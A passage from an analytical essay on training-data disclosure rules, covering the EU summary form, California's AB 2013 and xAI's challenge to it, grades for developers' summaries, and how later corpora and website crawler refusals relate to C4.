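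Critics also object to how the rule measures size. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, points out that the form does not specify whether to rank sites by file size, tokens or something else. For a model trained on several kinds of data, the ranking must be "representative" across all of them, which a company could interpret as permission to publish one combined list. An hour of video can easily take up a gigabyte, so a thousand hours could take up more space than all of C4. A combined list ranked by file size could therefore consist mostly of video sites, while a measure that favored text might leave them out.

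Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had proposed separate lists for text, images and video, each covering the top 5 percent of domains or 100,000 domains. They also wanted the lists weighted to show how much each site mattered. For studying a model's sources, I think the weights are a bigger loss than the separate lists, because a weighted list of even a thousand websites would show more about C4 than 1.5 million names without weights.

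### When someone else compiled the corpus

The domain rule applies only to pages that a company crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. If the company downloaded a free corpus that a third party compiled, it reports the corpus as a public dataset, with a name and a link. A company that trained a model on C4 could therefore write "C4", link to the Allen Institute's copy, and list no websites.

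This does little harm in C4's case because anyone can download the corpus and count the domains. It matters more when a company filters a public archive privately. The form lists Common Crawl snapshots as an example of a public dataset, and under its instructions, filtering a dataset does not create a new one. A company could therefore name Common Crawl, describe in general terms how it chose pages, and keep its filtered corpus private. Readers could look up the archive's contents but not which pages the company kept.

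Google made C4 from one Common Crawl snapshot. If the law had applied in 2019 and Google had never released its code, the company could apparently have met the requirement by naming that snapshot. It would have needed to provide the 1.5-million-name list only if it had used its own crawler.

The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they used content scraped from a particular domain that is not on the list.

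### Deadlines and the first requests for information

The duty applies in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** Companies must publish a summary by the time they put a new model on the EU market.
- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can enforce the duty.
- **2 August 2027:** Companies must have published summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

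A company may leave out information about an older model if recovering it would take disproportionate effort, but it must explain the gaps. Open Future warned in 2025 that companies might present new models as minor updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office will check whether companies have filled in the form properly, but not whether a model was trained on a particular work. Outsiders can seldom check this either, because membership inference is unreliable for single texts. A false answer could go unnoticed unless a lawsuit or an employee revealed it.

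The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Some questions were about security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had also contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that ignores a request gets another and can then be fined for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

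### Grades for 80 summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looks for the summaries and grades them on transparency and usefulness, two scales that *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) defines. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, comprehensive and detailed enough. Usefulness measures whether people can use a summary to exercise their rights, for example to find out whether a company scraped their website.

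An exhaustive search in January 2026 found only five summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. The Open Future analysts suspected that companies were waiting to see who would publish a full summary first. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December, 64 of them with grades.

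| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

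Small open developers got the best grades for the usefulness of their summaries. Seven summaries got an A+, none from a large company, and 27 got a D+ or lower.

Apertus and Microsoft's Phi-4 contrast most sharply. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Phi-4 got a D and an F. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend Apertus as an example for other developers. Readers can also check the Apertus summary against the published corpus, which they cannot do for Phi-4.

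AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains why so many summaries got low grades. No company had named the domains it crawled. Some smaller developers may have used only public datasets and so owed no list, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers. Mistral had not given its crawler's name, which website owners need to block it.

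Most companies named Common Crawl without specifying which snapshots they used, although the contents vary a lot between snapshots. Other answers were too vague to check. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Google covered whole families of models with one document, even where the models differed significantly.

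The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. Google has the most, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six and OpenAI and IBM with four each. IBM's place on this list is surprising, because it got full marks for data disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The number of missing summaries is uncertain. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and it found some of the existing summaries almost by accident, on pages that had no link to the model's other documentation. Companies may also dispute that every model needs its own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab says Sol might not need a separate summary if it is based on Luna.

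The grades are not legal rulings. Mozilla, which funded the research, had helped write the more demanding form that the Commission rejected, so the lab may interpret "sufficiently detailed" more strictly than the AI Office will. However that phrase is interpreted, the form explicitly requires the missing domain lists.

### California's twelve items

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The law applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022, including free services and open-weight models, with a few exceptions for security, aviation and defense. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. There is no official form, but the summary must address at least twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the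 full list from the judge in a case about the law.

The table below shows how a developer might answer for a model trained only on C4.

| Topic | Possible answer for C4 |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Common Crawl |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It teaches the model to predict text |
| Number of data points | About 365 million |
| Types of data points | English web pages |
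| Whether any are under copyright, trademark or patent | Yes |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed them | No |
| Whether they include personal information | Yes |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Unknown |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Yes, to remove boilerplate, duplicates and offensive pages |
| When the data was collected | April 2019 |
| When the developer first used it | 2019 |
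| Whether the developer used synthetic data | No |

These answers are very short, and they don't name any of the websites in C4. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup doubts that a developer with many datasets can group them all together, since this would seem to defeat the purpose of requiring developers to disclose "sources or owners". For example, if a developer bought several collections through a data broker, naming the broker would reveal very little about the collections.

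The first filings describe training data only in broad categories. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). Copyright holders cannot tell from the filing whether their work is included. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the filing dates the start of OpenAI's data collection to around 2018, and that xAI's filing also lists only broad groups.

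California's AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and its Justice Department has requested money to do so. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that, as of January 2026, the state's attorney general had not issued guidance on how much detail developers must disclose.

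### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI, the developer of Grok, has asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so even its ruling may not settle whether the law is constitutional. Developers must comply in the meantime.

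**Trade secrets.** In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI says that developers spend heavily to find good data that their rivals are not using, and that publishing the sources would show competitors where to find it. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property.

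California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance reveals anything valuable. Sokhansanj thinks xAI has a stronger argument about older models. The law covers models released as far back as 2022, two years before it passed, when developers could reasonably have expected to keep information about their training data private.

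**Compelled speech.** xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, under which California would need a compelling reason and a narrowly designed law. Judge Bernal instead treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give customers information about a product. The judge applied an intermediate test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

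xAI says the law fails even this test because consumers care about how well a model performs, not about its datasets. The judge was unconvinced, and gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model trained on certain medical data. Still, the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use to consumers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California and argues for a more lenient test for laws that give the public accurate information about products.

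California's two defenses are in tension. If brief summaries like OpenAI's satisfy the law, companies have little reason to fear for their trade secrets, but consumers learn almost nothing. Requiring enough detail to help consumers would strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

xAI argues that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended. Judge Bernal answered that xAI seemed to use the word "dataset" easily throughout its complaint, and that the list of twelve topics makes the term "high-level summary" clear enough for now.

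Developers also object to the work involved, and the Commission gave small companies a shorter domain list for this reason. Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small teams can publish good summaries, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the work but not about the risks, because a developer that trains only on open data reveals nothing its rivals can't already download and has less reason to fear that a summary will help someone sue.

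Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could undermine other AI disclosure laws across the country. Sokhansanj adds that xAI's reasoning could also apply to financial, environmental and health disclosures.

### Disclosure of individual works

Neither AB 2013 nor the EU form requires a list of individual works. AB 412, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on and answer copyright owners who ask about their own works.

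Opponents say developers could not comply, because no complete register matches copyrighted works to their text. Most pages in C4, for example, have no known author, and a single page may contain a photographer's caption, a quoted poem and many readers' comments.

The objection is strong against a duty to compile a full list, but weaker against a duty to search the corpus when an owner asks, which would be easier. The owner could supply the text, and the developer could look for it with a search engine like infini-gram. The search would miss edited or translated versions, and the developer would have to keep a searchable copy of the corpus.

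### Questions about bias and missing text

The Commission says the summaries may help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is and avoid discrimination. The form requires a developer to describe the languages in its data and the geographic, linguistic or demographic characteristics of what it crawled. The developer should also describe the regional or demographic makeup of its data as a whole, but only where this information is "readily available" and practical to provide. Developers seldom know who wrote a web page, so they can usually leave that part blank.

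California's law doesn't mention bias. xAI argued that the state was using the law to influence what models say, and quoted a passage about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Judge Bernal pointed out that those words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator. On appeal, though, California argues that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases may come from. It is hard to see how the filings so far do this. Orr notes that they give readers no way to compare how the data might affect different groups.

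Both laws cover filtering, but neither requires developers to report whose text a filter removed. AB 2013 requires them to state whether they cleaned the data and why. The EU form requires a general description of how they removed illegal content, and its instructions exclude methods of selecting data to make a model more capable. Open Future complains that a company could technically comply by writing that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

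The EU form also covers only the data left after processing, so readers cannot compare it with the company's original data. Google's blocklist mostly removed lawful text, so Google might not have had to mention the blocklist in Europe. In California, Google could have written that it removed offensive pages. A developer that used FineWeb-Edu's quality filter, which leaves almost no African American English, could satisfy both laws without mentioning the dialect.

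## Has documentation changed corpora or developers' conduct?

The makers of two influential later corpora, Dolma and FineWeb, did not adopt C4's blocklist, but they justify their choice of filters with benchmark scores rather than the 2021 study that showed whose writing the blocklist removed. Copyright disputes have had a more visible effect. Dolma's makers left out a well-known set of pirated books because of court cases. Many website owners have begun to refuse AI crawlers, but nobody has shown that published lists of sources caused this.

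### What later corpora did with C4's rules

The Pile has no blocklist of this kind either, but EleutherAI released it before Dodge and colleagues published their findings, so those findings could not have influenced it. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), EleutherAI filtered the Pile's web portion with a classifier that discarded pages unlike those Reddit users had linked to.

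Dolma and FineWeb came later, and their makers went through C4's rules to decide which were worth keeping.

| Rule in C4 | Dolma's web text | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pages with a banned word | Not used; classifiers remove hateful and sexual sentences | Not used; a list of web addresses removes adult sites |
| Remove lines without closing punctuation | Kept, for paragraphs | Replaced by a milder rule |
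| Remove pages with a curly bracket or "lorem ipsum" | Dropped | Kept |
| Keep pages scoring at least 0.99 for English | At least 0.5, with another program | At least 0.65, with another program |

Both teams tested rules by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing their scores. In the *Dolma* experiments, which used models with 1.2 billion parameters, C4's punctuation rule alone did better than the full set of C4 rules. The *Dolma* team kept the punctuation rule and added rules that DeepMind had written for its Gopher model.

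Penedo and colleagues also found that the punctuation rule gave the biggest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage. But it removed about 30 percent of the text, which they considered too much. They instead removed pages on which at most 12 percent of lines ended in punctuation, which removed about 10 percent of the text. Dolma's makers kept only the punctuation rule from C4, while FineWeb's makers rejected it and kept several others. Neither set of experiments measured whose text a rule removed.

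The teams must have known about the 2021 study. Two of its researchers, Jesse Dodge and Dirk Groeneveld, worked on Dolma. A third, Margaret Mitchell, worked on FineWeb alongside Colin Raffel, who had led the work on C4. The study may well have influenced them in ways they did not write down. The *Dolma* paper cites it when discussing benchmark contamination. A footnote acknowledges other research showing that toxicity classifiers, which Dolma's makers used instead of a blocklist, can discriminate against minorities.

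FineWeb's makers also looked for bias in the finished corpus and found that words such as "man" and "christian" were overrepresented. They found that a model trained on FineWeb predicted African American English tweets better than one trained on its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. This is consistent with the near-absence of the dialect from FineWeb-Edu. They published the result and still released FineWeb-Edu, because training on it raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

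Developers also have reasons to repeat earlier choices. Dolma's makers wanted to stay close to existing recipes so that their results would apply to other models. Dolma also contains C4, with the gaps left by its blocklist. The BigScience workshop, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, added filtered Common Crawl text to its corpus. Baack reports that its researchers said leaving this text out would be "too much of a departure" from earlier models and might invalidate comparisons with them.

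The study's influence on other researchers is easier to document. Deas and colleagues reused its dialect classifier and C4's blocklist to look for African American English in 12 open corpora.

### Changes that followed copyright disputes

Dolma's developers say they avoided sources like Books3, the collection of copyrighted books in the Pile, because it was at the center of lawsuits. Developers rarely name a public controversy over a source as their reason for leaving it out.

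*The New York Times* used the amount of its text in Common Crawl as evidence when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Baack, it also pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles from the archive. The newspaper could do this because the archive is public.

Blankvoort and colleagues note that such lawsuits also encourage secrecy. A developer who sees a rival sued over a named source can stop using such sources, but it is easier to stop naming them.

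### Which of C4's sources refuse crawlers

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) checked whether the websites behind three corpora, C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb, still allowed crawling. They examined about 14,000 domains. Nearly 4,000 were among the 2,000 largest sources of at least one corpus, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appear in all three.

For each domain, the researchers collected monthly copies of two documents from the Internet Archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024. These were robots.txt, which sets rules for crawlers by name, and the site's terms of service, a legal text that can forbid particular uses but that most crawlers ignore. The researchers counted a site's text as restricted by robots.txt if the site completely barred at least one of a group of crawlers that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common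 Crawl.

By April 2024, robots.txt restricted about 5 percent of C4's tokens, up from about 1 percent in mid-2023. Among C4's largest sources, it restricted at least 28 percent. Terms of service restricted about 45 percent of C4, but this figure is much less certain. A related estimate in the paper is 43 percent, plus or minus 15 points.

A "restricted" site may still allow most crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 percent of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, while the figures for Common Crawl and Meta were 13.3 percent and 4.1 percent. Some of these differences are probably accidental, because a site owner has to know each crawler's name to block it. About 4.5 percent of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web" but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's actual crawler. Anthropic told the researchers that it did not own the first two names.

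These restrictions did not change C4 itself, but they affect developers who want newer text and comply with them. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 percent of the three corpora's tokens by April 2025.

Later studies used other samples of websites, so they do not test that forecast. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6 percent of the million most visited sites barred OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, in September 2025, and 9.5 percent barred Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand, 25.2 percent barred GPTBot. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that 0.7 to 3.8 percent refused AI training, depending on the country. Refusal is therefore still rare on ordinary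 websites but common on the large ones that supply a disproportionate amount of text.

### Whose text remains

News sites restrict crawlers far more often than other sites do, so a crawler that obeys the rules collects a different mixture of text as well as less of it. Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt restricted nearly 45 percent of the news text from the largest sources in April 2024, up from 3 percent a year earlier. They expect new crawls to contain less news and forum text and a larger share from shops and organizations.

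News outlets also differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning.

| Rating of outlet | Share that barred GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

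GPTBot could collect text from 42 percent of neutral outlets, compared with 96 percent of right-leaning ones. Another study, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), found a similar gap. According to Lawenda's summary, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

Finished corpora show signs of this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb's tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 percent in a 2020 release to 0.26 percent in a 2025 one, but they do not claim that blocking caused the drop. They also report growth in "hyperpartisan" text, though their figures range from 12 to 55 percent depending on the rating and period. In some of these figures, "hyperpartisan" describes a site's audience. Word pairs typical of this text include "student" with "Yale" on the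 left and "Christ" with "Jesus" on the right, so the category apparently includes universities and religious sites as well as partisan news.

Text quality has not obviously declined. The share of FineWeb that the FineWeb-Edu classifier labels as educational rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

Developers can also pay for text they aren't allowed to crawl. Several newspapers that have licensing deals with OpenAI, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, allow its crawlers but block other AI crawlers. Open projects that depend on Common Crawl may therefore lose more news than the best-funded companies do.

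### Why sites began to refuse

Published source lists may have alerted some site owners. *The Washington Post* put its searchable ranking of C4's sites online in April 2023, and refusals began to rise sharply a few months later. But in August 2023 OpenAI announced that GPTBot would obey robots.txt, which let owners refuse it by name. Longpre and colleagues date the sharp rise to just after GPTBot and a similar Google crawler appeared. Publishers were also calling for a boycott and negotiating over licenses in those months, and no study separates the effects of these events.

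Many owners never chose to refuse AI training. Lawenda traced 78 percent of the refusals on the Czech list to default settings, nearly all of them at Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for merchants. Shoptet appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' files in August or September 2026. Without that line, the Czech rate would have been 0.84 percent instead of 3.82, so one company's software update can cause a sudden rise in refusals. On platforms where owners must switch the refusal on themselves, at most 2.1 percent do.

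Common Crawl's lists of websites undercount sites that refuse AI training, because a site that blocks its crawler seldom appears on them. In a random sample from Slovakia's official register of domains, 4.3 percent of reachable sites refused AI training, compared with 2.9 percent of those that were also on the Common Crawl list. C4's list of domains has less of this problem because it predates most of the blocking, but it omits every site created after April 2019.

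### What people write in dataset cards

Many developers now publish some documentation because the websites where they share datasets ask for it. Hugging Face, the largest of these, provides a template for a "dataset card", with sections on what a dataset contains, how its makers created it and what to consider before using it.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analyzed the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9 percent had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95.0 percent of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 had something in all five main sections, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with cards but no downloads. This doesn't show that a good card attracts users, since makers of popular datasets also have more reason to write one.

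In the top 100 dataset cards, the section on considerations, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, made up 2.1 percent of the text, far less than the text about file formats.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) had people judge the content of 321 cards. Its figures count partial answers as well as complete ones:

- 68 percent of the cards described the dataset.
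- 17 percent explained how its makers created it.
- 9 percent covered considerations for use.
- 18 percent stated who had produced the source data.

The questions that dataset makers most often leave blank are those about people, as in the datasheets for the Pile and Dolma. Makers of scraped corpora often don't know the answers. But many datasets on Hugging Face are small, and their makers could at least describe how they collected the data.

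These studies measure what people write, but it is harder to find out whether anyone reads a card before choosing a dataset. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate cards, and the raters preferred those that described the dataset's content more fully, but someone can rate a card highly and still choose a dataset for its size.

### From a legal duty to changed conduct

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that can keep a disclosure law from achieving anything.

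**The specification gap** is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. California, for example, requires developers to state whether their data includes personal information, but a person can't learn from a "yes" whether a company used theirs.

Weak enforcement may keep California's disclosure law from changing what companies do. The general statute that probably applies allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and individuals can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money. An honest summary of its training data could expose a company to a copyright suit worth far more, so the company might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

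Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels, which advocates of dataset documentation often cite as an example to follow. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing. Regulators can test food in a laboratory, but they have no comparable way to check a summary of training data when they have only the finished model.

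To close the **impact gap** between accurate disclosure and better conduct, customers have to understand the information and have a better product to switch to, and companies have to respond by improving their data. If all the leading models learn from nearly the whole public web, a customer who dislikes this has no leading model to switch to. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring too much is less risky for a producer than declaring too little. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter.

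The first problem for documenting bias is that the rules don't require developers to disclose it. Even if California's law were perfectly enforced, developers would give twelve accurate answers about C4 without mentioning any dialect.

### Which level of access a bias check needs

Shen and colleagues also sort disclosures into levels. The last column below applies their levels to C4.

| Level | What outsiders get | What it would show about C4 |
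|---|---|---|
| 1a: Dataset information | A description of the contents and processing | That Google used a blocklist |
| 1b: Supply chain | Where the data came from and on what terms | That the text came from Common Crawl |
| 2a: Membership | An answer to whether a given text is in the data | Whether one particular page survived |
| 2b: Subset | A part or sample of the data | Rough shares of common kinds of text |
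| 2c: Full access | All the data for at least one stage of training | The makeup of everything that remained |

In their view, judging whether data is representative takes at least a large random sample. This works for common features, but a random sample of 100,000 C4 documents would contain only about 70 that the tweet-trained classifier would label as African American English. That is enough to show that the dialect is scarce, but too few to study how its writers use it.

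Researchers could also use membership queries to measure how well a corpus covers different groups of people, a use the scheme does not allow for. A researcher could gather thousands of web pages by people of known backgrounds, ask whether each is in the corpus, and compare the inclusion rates between groups. This would reveal unequal coverage without exposing the developer's data, but not whether the crawler had missed the pages or a filter had removed them. Shen and colleagues note that no current policy requires companies to answer such queries.

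Even full access to a developer's training data leaves out the pages a filter removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure how C4's blocklist affected dialects only because they rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist. A law meant to reveal this kind of bias would have to cover the text before filtering, or require the developer to compare it with the filtered text and publish the result.

Checking the data also isn't enough to determine whether the model is biased. A developer can give extra weight to underrepresented text during training, and Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

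### Would the reasons help more than the contents?

Orr objects that even a complete list of contents leaves out why developers made their choices. Developers build datasets through improvised, repeated decisions, but documentation presents these as one orderly plan. This makes the choices look inevitable, and outsiders lose the chance to contest them. For the companies' own crawlers, outsiders don't even know how the software picks pages to fetch.

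Google's paper on C4 explained that the blocklist was there to remove offensive text, but not why the team had borrowed a list written for a search box. The engineers did so partly to avoid writing their own, but this became public only in Orr's interview three years later. Anyone who had known it in 2019 would have had good grounds to ask for a better list.

But knowing why Google chose the list would not have revealed its effect. The rule, the code and the list were public from the start, and a reader could have guessed that the rule would remove some harmless pages about sex or gay people. Dodge and colleagues had to examine the removed text to learn that only 31 percent of the removed documents were in largely sexual clusters, and they could do so without knowing Google's reasons.

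FineWeb's makers, by contrast, published the reasons for their choices. They trained more than 70 models to test those choices and explained what each test showed. A critic can therefore see that they chose rules by their effect on eight benchmarks and can argue for adding a benchmark that includes other dialects. Such reasons make a decision easier to challenge, but the critic still needs measurements to show that the decision did harm.

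### Disclosure that works through other people

Because few chatbot users will ever read a datasheet, some critics conclude that disclosure is pointless. Shen and colleagues instead recommend writing disclosure laws for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn technical records into something the public can use. Competitors can also check each other's claims, and US law lets them sue over misleading labels.

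The public learned what C4 contains from others who examined the files. Most people who have heard that it includes white nationalist websites learned it from the *Washington Post*, directly or secondhand. Regulators can also act for the public, as the EU's AI Office began to do when it asked developers for missing summaries.

The reply is convincing, but it assumes that these intermediaries get something worth examining. Reporters and researchers learned about C4 from its text and its full list of domains, not from a summary. When the Dublin lab examined the EU summaries, it often found little to report except that they were vague.

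Scrutiny also falls mainly on developers who are already open. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that journalists and scholars have to study open corpora in place of closed ones, and calls the *Post*'s use of C4 as a stand-in for ChatGPT's data a "necessary but insufficient approximation". Critics faulted C4 for years over a blocklist that anyone could inspect, but outsiders could not have measured what a worse blocklist removed from ChatGPT's data, if OpenAI used one.
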